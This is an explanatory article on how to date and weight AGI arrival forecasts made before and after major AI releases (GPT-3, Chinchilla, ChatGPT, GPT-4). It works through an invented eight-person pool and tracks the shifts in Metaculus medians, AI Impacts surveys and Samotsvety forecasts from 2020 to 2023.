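# How to treat AI forecasts made before ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other major releases

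## The problem, the choices and an example pool

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. There is no established method for predicting when it will arrive, so people who need a date rely on forecasts from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, and websites where anyone can post and update an estimate. Several AI releases between 2020 and 2023 changed what many forecasters expected, and anyone who combines forecasts from before and after such a release has to decide how much weight to give the older ones.

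Benjamin Todd faced that decision in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts published in March 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. One group he reviewed was superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range political and economic questions. He gave every group some weight, but listed among the weaknesses of the superforecasters' answers that they dated from 2022, before ChatGPT. He could instead have dropped their answers or tried to estimate what the same people would have said a year later. These choices lead to different dates for AGI, sometimes several years apart, and a reader who sees only the final date can't tell which choice produced it.

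### Forecasts, pools and information dates

A forecast here is one person's answer to when AGI will arrive. Most forecasters have a range of dates in mind. The usual summary is the median arrival year, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist. Someone with a median of 2040 puts half of the probability on AGI arriving in 2040 or earlier and half on it arriving later or never.

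A pool is the set of individual forecasts that someone wants to combine into one. The combined forecast is called the aggregate, and it can be, for example, the mean or median of the pool. "Median" can refer to either one forecaster's middle estimate or the middle of the pool, and the two are easy to confuse. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, asked its participants for a low, a middle and a high date for "advanced AI". Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 2060 as the superforecasters' answer, with a range from 2035 to 2120. Some thirty superforecasters each named a middle year, and 2060 is the median of those years, so it is a median of medians.

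The XPT forecast also applies only to the definition in its question, which required a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to unmask it, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. After the tournament, the organisers asked about AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, or an equally deep economic transformation. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median answer was a 13% chance by 2070. The later survey had more respondents and no prizes for accuracy, but most of the gap between the two forecasts probably comes from the wording.

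A pool that mixes definitions will therefore show differences unrelated to the forecasts' age. Reviewers do sometimes mix them. For example, 80,000 Hours treats the XPT superforecasters as having used the same definition as the AGI question on Metaculus, a website that aggregates forecasts from its users. According to Hadshar, the XPT question contained only some of the criteria in Metaculus's stricter question, so its definition was easier to meet.

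The information date of a forecast is the date the forecaster answered, since the answer can't reflect anything later. It can differ from the publication date. For a small group that writes quickly, the two dates are close. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with a strong track record, met on 21 January 2023 to discuss when AGI would arrive and published the results on 24 January, so the information date is 21 January. Three days rarely matter, but the lag can be much longer, and a forecast can then come out after a major release that none of the forecasters had seen when they answered.

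### Capability shocks, and the releases of 2020 to 2023

A capability shock is an AI release or result after which many informed forecasters revise their expectations within a short time. A forecast is pre-shock if its information date falls before the shock and post-shock if that date falls after it. Both labels are relative to a named shock, so the same forecast can be post-shock for one shock and pre-shock for a later one.

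GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, is the earliest release that matters here. Its paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), came out in May 2020, but *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the unveiling to July, so the release is best dated to mid-2020. The model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), over 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. It could do tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, given a few examples or none, which GPT-2 mostly could not.

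In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reported that existing language models were too large for the amount of text used to train them. Its model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and used the same amount of computing as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. For forecasters who reasoned from computing, this meant that a given amount of it produced more capability than people had assumed.

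In April Google announced PaLM, a very large language model. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) still listed PaLM as the best language model from outside OpenAI on four of seven standard benchmarks. On 6 April OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which produces photorealistic images from typed descriptions. *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) illustrated the system with a picture it had made from the words "a corgi on a beach".

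*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato in May. Gato was a single network trained on 604 tasks, and with the same weights it could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It scored over half of what an expert system scored on more than 450 of the tasks, which is some way short of mastery, but it added breadth in a single system. Hadshar records that when some XPT participants argued that generalisation would prove hard, others replied that Gato generalised impressively. The XPT superforecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, so their answers are post-shock for Gato but pre-shock for ChatGPT, which was released thirty days later.

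OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational language model, on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022, so much of the capability had existed for months before the release let many more people try it. Few people at OpenAI expected the reaction. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a staff betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000 and ChatGPT reached a million within five days.

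GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Its most widely reported result was its score on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI estimated to be in the top 10% of test takers, compared with the bottom 10% for GPT-3.5. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* later re-examined that estimate. The correction matters less for dating forecasts, because people who answered in April 2023 had read the original figure and could have been influenced by it.

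This doesn't prove that each of these releases was a capability shock. The definition depends on what forecasters did afterwards, so an impressive system may not qualify if people had already expected it. A release can also shock outsiders while being close to what its makers expected. GPT-4 was partly predictable to OpenAI, which forecast the model's final loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) soon after the training run began, by extrapolating from much smaller models.

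There is decent evidence that outsiders were surprised in this period. Kelsey Piper and a co-author concluded that language models had surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most others in 2022 and 2023. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) go further and write that prediction markets often move quickly towards earlier dates after major releases. But they cite the 80,000 Hours review for this, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent finding.

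Major releases are also too frequent to treat each one as a shock. Sarma and colleagues report that four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. If each release had made all earlier forecasts obsolete, a forecast made in that period would have lasted about a week.

### What to do with an old forecast

Whoever combines a pool that straddles a shock has to settle which forecasts are too old to count in full, and then what to do with them. A staleness rule settles the first matter, and it comes in two kinds:

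- A calendar-based rule depends only on a forecast's age, for example "anything more than twelve months old".
- An event-based rule depends on whether a particular event has happened since the forecaster answered, for example "anything from before 30 November 2022".

The spring 2022 cluster is awkward to use in an event-based rule because it has no single date. Whoever applies the rule has to pick a day, and that choice determines whether forecasts from April 2022 count as before or after the cluster.

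Neither kind of rule says how to treat a forecast that fails it. There are four main treatments:

- Excluding a forecast means leaving it out of the aggregate.
- Down-weighting means leaving it in but letting it count for less than a fresh one.
- Shifting means moving it by the change seen in people who answered both before and after the shock, as an estimate of what its author would say now.
- Keeping it as a record of earlier views means publishing it under its own date, apart from the current aggregate, as evidence of what people expected at the time.

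Making no adjustment for age is also a choice. It gives every forecast full weight, which amounts to assuming that the people who made the older forecasts would give the same answers today.

### An invented pool of eight forecasts

The pool below is invented. Eight people, P1 to P8, use the same definition of AGI, and each gives a median arrival year. All dates are the first of the month. Someone combines their forecasts on 1 November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT and almost eight months after GPT-4.

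| Forecaster | First answer | Revised answer | Latest answer | Age of latest answer on 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | June 2022: 2060 | none | 2060 | 17 months |
| P2 | August 2022: 2055 | April 2023: 2043 | 2043 | 7 months |
| P3 | October 2022: 2050 | June 2023: 2040 | 2040 | 5 months |
| P4 | October 2022: 2046 | none | 2046 | 13 months |
| P5 | January 2023: 2042 | none | 2042 | 10 months |
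| P6 | May 2023: 2036 | none | 2036 | 6 months |
| P7 | October 2023: 2034 | none | 2034 | 1 month |
| P8 | October 2023: 2044 | none | 2044 | 1 month |

The natural starting point is to take each person's latest answer and count all eight equally. The mean is

(2060 + 2043 + 2040 + 2046 + 2042 + 2036 + 2034 + 2044) / 8 = 2043.1.

In order, the years are 2034, 2036, 2040, 2042, 2043, 2044, 2046 and 2060. With eight answers, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth, at 2042.5. The untreated aggregates are therefore a mean of 2043.1 and a median of 2042.5.

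The mean and median are close together, but an extreme answer affects them differently. If P1 had said 2100 instead of 2060, the mean would be five years later, at 2048.1, and the median would still be 2042.5. This matters especially for old forecasts, because when most people have moved towards earlier dates, answers that haven't been updated tend to be at the late end of the range.

Using the revised answers from P2 and P3 lowers the mean by 2.75 years, before anyone applies a staleness rule. If the person compiling the pool had missed the two revisions and used everyone's first answer, the mean would be 2045.9 and the median 2045.

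If ChatGPT is the shock, two of the latest answers are pre-shock, those of P1 and P4. If GPT-4 is the shock, there are three, because P5 answered in January 2023, between the two releases. P1 and P4 are also the hard cases because neither returned to the question, so we can't tell whether P1 looked at ChatGPT and still forecast 2060 or stopped paying attention.

The eight people's forecasts also differ for reasons unrelated to when they answered. P4 answered 2046 before ChatGPT's release, only two years later than the 2044 that P8 gave in October 2023. P7 and P8 answered on the same day, after the same releases, but their forecasts are ten years apart.

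## Finding out what each forecast could have known

Every answer in the invented pool has an exact date, but many published forecasts come with only a publication date. Using that date makes a forecast look newer than it is, and can mislabel a pre-shock forecast as post-shock.

Survey organisers usually report the response dates in a methods section or an appendix. Both the first and last day are worth recording. If a calculation needs a single date, the last day fits the definition best, because no answer can reflect anything that happened later.

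### Late publication

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The 2022 wave accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August 2022. AI Impacts published *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) on 4 August, and Grace (2022) announced the main results in a blog post the same day. Dating the wave by those two pages would place it one day after the survey closed.

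The journal version took much longer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2022 and 2023 waves together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025. The last 2022 answers came nearly four months before ChatGPT, but the journal's date would place them almost three years after it. The article's text doesn't help to date the answers either, because it mentions a medal that DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof won in 2024, after all the respondents had answered.

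Grace and colleagues say the 2023 wave ran from 5 to 24 October, but according to their appendix, on 5 and 10 October the organisers only announced the survey. They invited a pilot group, about a tenth of the recipients, on 11 October and everyone else on 15 October. None of the releases from the previous section fell between 5 and 15 October, so the difference doesn't matter here, but it would for a survey that opened the week before GPT-4 came out.

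A wrong date can also change the forecast itself. ESPAI respondents answered in years from the time of the survey. They estimated, for example, how many years it would take to reach an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts put the combined 2022 answer at 36.6 years and converted it to 2059. Adding 36.6 years to 2025, the year of the journal article, would give 2062, which the respondents never forecast. Grace and colleagues give 2060 for the same 2022 survey, so someone who found both pages could easily enter the same answers twice, as one survey from 2022 and another from 2025.

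Press coverage adds a further delay. AI Impacts collected the answers to its 2022 survey before ChatGPT's release, but nine of the ten notable citations it lists are from 2023, after the release, in outlets such as *The New York Times*, Bloomberg and *The Economist*.

In an earlier survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned machine-learning researchers in 2019, before GPT-3 came out, and published the results in June 2022. Dating the answers by publication would place them almost two years after GPT-3. Hadshar labels this survey 2022 in one place and 2019 in another. Both labels are normal in citations, but only 2019 is the information date.

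### Reposted papers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI in November 2012, participants in two conferences on general AI in December 2012, members of the Greek AI association in April 2013, and 100 highly cited AI researchers in May 2013. A short version appeared in 2014 and the full chapter in 2016. A copy went up on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, in August 2025, so search results can now show the survey with a 2025 date.

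The mistake is easy to miss because the forecast doesn't look out of place in 2025. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040, which is earlier than the ESPAI answer from 2022. A reader who expects old forecasts to predict later dates would have no reason to check.

The questionnaire contains better clues. Its list of possible arrival years began at 2012. More than seven years before GPT-3, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most, and 47.9% of respondents chose cognitive science while 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind every release in the previous section.

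The two surveys also define HLMI differently. Müller and Bostrom used it for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. ESPAI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The older definition is much easier to meet, so correcting the date would not make the two forecasts comparable.

### Surveys that straddle a release

The XPT organisers ran their follow-up, the postmortem survey, from November 2022 to February 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, during the survey. Hadshar points out the overlap but reports the answers as one set. The 78 superforecasters behind the 13% chance of AGI by 2070 could therefore include some who had used ChatGPT and some who had never heard of it.

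The best remedy is to ask the organisers for the date of each response, which online survey software normally records. Without those dates, the midpoint of the survey period is a bad substitute, because here it falls around the end of December and would class every answer as post-ChatGPT. Assuming that answers arrived evenly over the period isn't much better. About a quarter of the period came before the release, but people tend to answer soon after an invitation or a reminder. If the invitations went out in early November, most of the answers could be from before ChatGPT.

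It is safer to label the whole set "mixed" and calculate the aggregate twice, once treating the undated answers as pre-shock and once as post-shock. Suppose we knew only that P5 in the invented pool had answered between November 2022 and February 2023. Someone excluding all answers from before ChatGPT would have to drop P1 and P4, and perhaps P5. Dropping P5 as well changes the mean of the remaining answers by less than half a year, so the missing date hardly matters. If the difference were several years, it would be more honest to publish both results.

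Repeated questions can also help show whether forecasters changed their minds. Participants in both the XPT and its postmortem survey estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, which gives no sign of a large change of mind. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but the number of experts answering rose from 10 to 58, so much of the fall may come from different people answering. This is a weak check on the AGI forecasts, because someone could bring their AGI date forward without changing their growth forecast.

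### Reviews that combine several dates

A review has one publication date, but the forecasts in it can be years apart. Grace and colleagues compare their results with four other judgement-based forecasts:

- Holden Karnofsky's, from 2021, with a median of 2060
- Ajeya Cotra's, from 2022, with a median of 2040
- Samotsvety's, from January 2023, with a median of 2043
- Metaculus's, with a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025

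They don't average these numbers, but a reader easily could. Using the later Metaculus figure, the mean is 2043.5. This mean has no single information date. Three of the four numbers are from January 2023 or earlier, so it would be wrong to call it a 2025 forecast, but it isn't a 2023 forecast either. A reader would have to separate the components again before applying any staleness rule.

Grace and colleagues attribute the list to a literature review that the research organisation Epoch published in January 2023. The 2025 Metaculus figure can't have been in that review, so they must have added it later. A review's date therefore doesn't establish the dates of the forecasts attributed to it, even when the review looks like the original source.

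Hadshar's comparison table covers an even longer period, from a survey that researchers answered in 2016 to Samotsvety's meeting in January 2023. It also has separate entries for Cotra's views in 2020 and 2022, which show how she changed her mind. But anyone averaging the table would count her twice, once with a forecast she had already replaced. Fixing both problems requires the tedious work of tracing each number to the survey or post it came from, giving it that source's information date, and keeping only the latest answer from each person or group.

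### Forecasting platforms

A question on a platform such as Metaculus has at least three dates: the day it opened, the day each user last revised their forecast, and the day someone read the displayed median. The opening date matters least, since users can revise for years afterwards. For an individual forecast, the information date is the day the user last revised it.

The displayed median is harder to date. If the invented pool were a platform question opened in June 2022, a visitor on 1 November 2023 would have seen a median of 2042.5 and could have accurately reported it "as of 1 November 2023". But P1's forecast would have been 17 months old, and only P7 and P8 would have answered in the previous month. Platforms can give recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The display date is therefore the latest possible information date for the median, and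 many of the forecasts behind it will be older.

A platform median is almost useless without a date. The two Metaculus figures above are for the same question but are eight years apart. Even a year can be too vague. Grace and colleagues' reference list shows that they visited the Metaculus page on 21 January 2025, nine months before their article came out.

Hadshar handles this well in her July 2023 post. She compared the XPT forecasts with Metaculus medians from 31 October 2022, the day the XPT forecasters stopped updating, although newer medians were available. Neither set of forecasts could therefore reflect ChatGPT.

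### People who knew before the public

Information dates reflect what a forecaster could have known from public sources, but some people knew more. This gap was smaller for ChatGPT, because OpenAI had made closely related models available to developers before it launched the chatbot. One was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI later counted as part of the GPT-3.5 series that ChatGPT came from. FindAIList, a third-party directory of AI models, lists the model's release date as March 2022.

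Few outsiders could have recognised it as a new generation at the time. AIwire (2022), a trade publication, noted in the week after ChatGPT's launch that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5. But developers could see what the model could do without knowing its name. If an AI researcher used it in spring 2022 and answered ESPAI that July, their forecast would count as pre-ChatGPT, even though they had already seen much of the capability that surprised other people in December.

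GPT-4 was a better-kept secret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release and three months before ChatGPT's. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, and more than 50 took part, from fields including AI alignment, cybersecurity, biological and nuclear risk, economics and law.

The early testers saw a slightly different model from the one the public got. OpenAI kept working on GPT-4 after it had "finished training", and the released version could handle longer texts and solved problems better than some of the versions the testers had used. Even so, they had seen a good deal of GPT-4 while other people were still forecasting from GPT-3 and its relatives.

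Before the launch, OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, to predict how the timing and publicity of GPT-4's release would affect the speed of AI development elsewhere. They could have done this without using the model, but they presumably knew it was coming. Superforecaster panels draw on people with similar records, so a panel that answered in early 2023 could have included someone who knew about GPT-4.

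Some XPT experts may also have tested GPT-4 before its release. They included specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk, and OpenAI was recruiting testers from those fields during the tournament's last months. This doesn't show that anyone did both. The experts all answered before GPT-4 was released, but it is slightly less safe to assume that none of them had inside knowledge of it.

Early access to a model doesn't change an information date, but it does change when the shock reached the forecaster. The 2022 ESPAI had 738 respondents, so a few insiders would barely affect its median. It also closed on 3 August 2022, so hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have tested GPT-4 before answering. Access matters much more in a pool of eight forecasters, or when a forecast comes from one named person at an AI company, and it is then worth asking what the person had seen. If they won't or can't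 say, it is more accurate to record their access as "unknown" than as "none".

### A form for each source

Filling in the same five entries for every source reveals these problems before anyone chooses a staleness rule. The table shows the entries for four surveys. In the last two columns, "none" refers only to the releases of 2020 to 2023. The ESPAI entries include the survey's second measure, full automation of labour (FAOL), which requires machines to be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

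| Source | Dates of answering | Date of publication | Definition | Access to unreleased models | Releases during the fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | November 2012 to May 2013 | 2014 (short version), 2016 (full chapter), August 2025 (repost) | HLMI: most professions, at least as well as a typical human | None | None |
| ESPAI 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 4 August 2022 (first results), October 2025 (journal) | HLMI: every task; FAOL: every occupation | Unknown; GPT-4 unlikely outside OpenAI | None |
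| XPT postmortem survey | November 2022 to February 2023; individual dates missing | July 2023 | AGI: cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally deep economic transformation | Unknown; GPT-4 possible for some experts and forecasters | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023; first invitations on 11 October | October 2025 (journal) | HLMI and FAOL, as in 2022 | Unknown | None |

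## How AGI forecasts moved from 2020 to 2023, and why

ChatGPT looks less like the single turning point of these years when each forecast is dated by the information it was based on. Metaculus forecasters changed their forecasts most in spring 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT's release. AI researchers as a group had hardly changed theirs by that summer, but they gave much earlier dates when AI Impacts surveyed them again in October 2023.

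### The two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about the arrival of AGI, and it is easy to quote the figure from one as if it came from the other. The easier question opened on 18 January 2020. Its original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, required a single system that could do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the standard needed to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
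- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus later gave the same question a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). It is the "weak" question below. The "strong" question requires much more. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written after GPT-4's release, the system must pass a two-hour test in which judges try to expose it as an AI, assemble a car from instructions or a demonstration, and have expert knowledge in many fields.

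Readings recorded at the time are enough to reconstruct most of the history of the two medians. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) gives a reading from 12 April 2022, and commenters added older ones. A blog post, *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), has eight readings from April to December 2022. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gives both medians as they stood ten days after GPT-4 came out.

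| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Comment under Leong's 2022 post |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Same comment |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong's 2022 post |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
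| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | – | Same blog post |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 | – | Same blog post |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| Early 2023 | – | 2039 | Grace and colleagues |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 | Leong's 2023 post |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |

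Leong's 2022 post and the comment with the readings for 2020 and 2021 mention only "AGI", but they almost certainly mean the weak question. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, described its criteria as four tasks that were "already almost solved", which would be an odd description of the strong question, since that one includes assembling a car. Leong also reported a six-year drop to 2036, so the median before the drop was about 2042. That matches The Decoder's figure for the weak question and is some fifteen years earlier than its figure for the strong one. Anyone who took the 2032 low for a strong-AGI forecast and compared it with mid-2057 would wrongly conclude that forecasters had pushed their estimate back by 25 years, because the two dates are forecasts for different questions.

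GPT-3 is a natural explanation for the first fall, from 2050 to 2032, since it came out between the two readings. But the question started with only about 20 forecasters, so a handful of newcomers could have moved the median. The return to 2047 by October 2021 is harder to explain. Greg Colbourn, who posted the readings, wondered whether people had lost confidence when no GPT-4 appeared. Someone who switched from the 2050 figure to the 2032 one in August 2020, because they thought GPT-3 had made the older forecasts obsolete, would have seen nearly all of the change reversed within fourteen months.

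The drop in spring 2022 lasted longer. The weak median went from October 2042 to January 2029 in roughly ten weeks, and on the afternoon of 19 April it moved five months earlier in under three hours. Leong attributed the first part of the drop to recent papers. The timing fits, since Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 had all appeared in the previous few weeks. Gato followed in May, and the median fell by another three years between 21 April and 19 June.

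Even people trying to predict this movement underestimated it. Metaculus (2020) asked in July of that year when its top forecasters would expect AGI as of 1 July 2022, and 81 people answered before the question closed on 26 April 2022. Their combined median was May 2035, with only a 25% chance of a date before May 2031. The top forecasters' actual date on 1 July 2022 was June 2030. Some of the 81 answers may have been almost two years old by then, which would help explain the miss.

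The weak median hardly moved after ChatGPT's release. It was in 2028 on 31 October and had reached October 2027 by 9 December, nine days after the release. The blogger had checked partly to see whether ChatGPT had made a difference, and concluded that if so, it was "not by much". That is a short time, though, and the median was already only about five years away, so it had less room to move by many years.

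The strong median had more room to fall. It fell by about 17 years between spring and the end of October 2022, by only one more year between then and early 2023, and by another six or seven years by spring 2023, after GPT-4 had come out.

### When the fall of 2022 began

Commenters under Leong's 2023 post disagreed about when the strong median turned. Gabe M fitted a straight line to its history and found that the predicted date came forward by 5.5 years for every year that passed. At that rate, the predicted date and the current date would have coincided on 9 October 2025. The writer Gwern objected that the curve looked more like an upside-down V, with dates drifting later through 2021 and then dropping steeply from about December. Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato, DALL-E 2 and Flamingo, a DeepMind model that handles images and text together, were obvious candidates to explain a break in February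 2022 or later, but he could remember nothing pivotal in December.

Gabe M then refitted the line using only predictions from 2022 onwards. The new line fell by 16 years per year and put AGI at October 31, 2023. Both of his dates have since passed, and 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 forecasters on the strong question still expected AGI years away, with a median of 2033.

A third commenter, dsj, thought the data were too noisy to pin the break to a month, because some predictions made in early 2022 gave later dates than those made in late 2021. To dsj, the data suggested one steep update in early 2022 and little change afterwards. A possible trigger was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning and had begun to attract attention around then.

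The dated readings suggest that the main drop came in spring 2022. The strong median was still at mid-2057 about a year before The Decoder's article. The weak median fell by about 18 years between October 2021 and July 2022, but it had fallen only about five years by early April. The decline may have started in December 2021, but most of it came after Chinchilla and PaLM, so a forecast from January or February 2022 is best treated as predating the main drop.

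### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asked very similar questions in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The table shows the years by which the respondents' combined chance reached 50%, according to Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues say the 2022 HLMI figure moved from 2059 to 2060 because they made small changes to their code and data cleaning.

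Researchers answered the 2022 survey in the summer, after GPT-3 and all of that spring's releases. Their HLMI date was still only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey, and their FAOL date was 28 years later. The Metaculus median for weak AGI had just moved almost 14 years earlier. If the spring releases were a capability shock, they shocked people who follow AGI forecasts closely, and most AI researchers don't. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

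Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the year for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. Other answers moved much less. The year for a 10% chance of HLMI went from 2029 to 2027. Both surveys also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. The 50% years for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later.

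The 10% date for HLMI moved by fewer calendar years than the 50% date, but the time remaining until each fell by a similar proportion. Respondents put a 10% chance of HLMI about seven years away in 2022 and about four years away in 2023, a drop of roughly 40%. The 50% date went from 37 years away to 24, a drop of about a third. Both drops are partly because more than a year passed between the surveys.

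The 11 tasks that moved later and the answers about writing simple Python code don't fit so easily with the idea that researchers saw ChatGPT and concluded that everything would happen sooner. The 2022 respondents expected AI to write such code around 2027, and the 2023 respondents moved the date to 2025, but 80,000 Hours thinks AI could perhaps already do it in 2023. If researchers had been updating mainly on what the new systems could visibly do, the Python forecast should have been one of the first to reflect that.

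The comparison with 2016 is also mixed. Grace and colleagues trace 18 tasks back to that survey, and later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. They also expected the work of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople to take longer to automate, though not the work of AI researchers. The large shift towards earlier dates was therefore mostly in answers to the broadest questions, HLMI and FAOL, over fourteen months.

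### Samotsvety, Cotra and Kokotajlo

Forecasts from individuals and small groups make it clearer who changed their mind. In 2022 the members of Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042 and a 73% chance by 2100. In January 2023 they gave it 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Samotsvety described the old numbers as "a bit lower", which understates the change, because they now considered AGI about as likely by 2030 as they had previously considered it by late 2042.

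The members still disagreed widely in January. The years by which they each gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041. Grace and colleagues list 2043 for the group, a figure that the reviewers who compiled it presumably interpolated.

Samotsvety met seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, with nearly the same members as before, so comparing its new forecasts with its earlier ones is the closest thing in the record to a test of ChatGPT's effect. The members didn't name ChatGPT when they explained the change, and only some of their reasons concerned new releases. They said they had spent more time on the arguments and had come to rely more on thinking through AI progress year by year, and less on general base rates for new technologies. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest systems, seen other people build new applications on them, and noted Microsoft's talks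 about investing more in OpenAI.

Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts to earlier dates before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Cotra, who had published a forecast of transformative AI based on trends in computing, changed her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, moved sharply towards earlier dates in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released. Excluding all forecasts made before ChatGPT would discard both of their forecasts, even though they already included large updates.

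As Epoch AI warns in its review, the sizes of these moves aren't directly comparable because the definitions differ. The direction is easier to compare, since we measure each forecaster only against their own earlier answer.

### New people and changed minds

An aggregate forecast can move because different people answer, and this composition change can look exactly like a change of mind. In the invented pool, P1 to P4 first answered in 2022 and had a mean of 2052.8, while P5 to P8 first answered in 2023 and had a mean of 2039. The second mean is almost 14 years earlier, although neither includes a revised forecast. P2 and P3 answered twice, and their forecasts moved by 12 and 10 years. Those revisions are better evidence of a real change, but they come from only two of the four people who could have answered again.

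The same problem came up on Metaculus on the day of Leong's 2022 post. Basil Halperin asked whether existing forecasters had revised their dates or new forecasters with earlier dates had joined, and noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. Another commenter suspected that the papers, alarmed discussion on the forum LessWrong and attention from a popular blog had drawn in the newcomers. Their forecasts could have been a thoughtful response to the papers or, in the commenter's words, "panic and following the crowd".

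If all 70 newcomers gave dates earlier than the new median, the aggregate would have moved from the 50th percentile of the original forecasts to about the 38th without anyone revising. The median of 354 forecasts falls between the 177th and 178th. Subtracting the 70 newcomers leaves about the 107th of the original 284, counting from the earliest, whereas the old median was at about the 142nd. AGI forecasts are so spread out that this shift could amount to several years, perhaps even the whole six-year drop that Leong reported. If Metaculus gave recent forecasts extra weight, the newcomers would have had an even larger effect.

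This is the extreme case, and it can't easily explain why the median went on falling to 2029. But turnover continued. The Decoder reported 747 forecasters by spring 2023, so at least 62% of them had joined since March 2022. Without each person's forecast history, nobody can tell how much of the total fall came from people changing their minds. Halperin pointed out that newcomers' forecasts are informative too. Someone who wants the best current estimate may not care why the median moved, but the reason matters a great deal to someone estimating what the 2021 forecasters would say now.

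The Metaculus medians were also inconsistent with each other. On 24 March 2023, the median forecast was about two years for weak AGI and about ten for strong AGI, a gap of roughly eight years. On a third question, the median time from weak AGI to superintelligence was only 42.6 months, yet superintelligence should not arrive before strong AGI. A commenter pointed this out, and another replied that the criteria differed. The explanation may simply be that different people answered each question.

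Changes in who responded are a smaller concern for the surveys of AI researchers, but still a concern. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added four more venues, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

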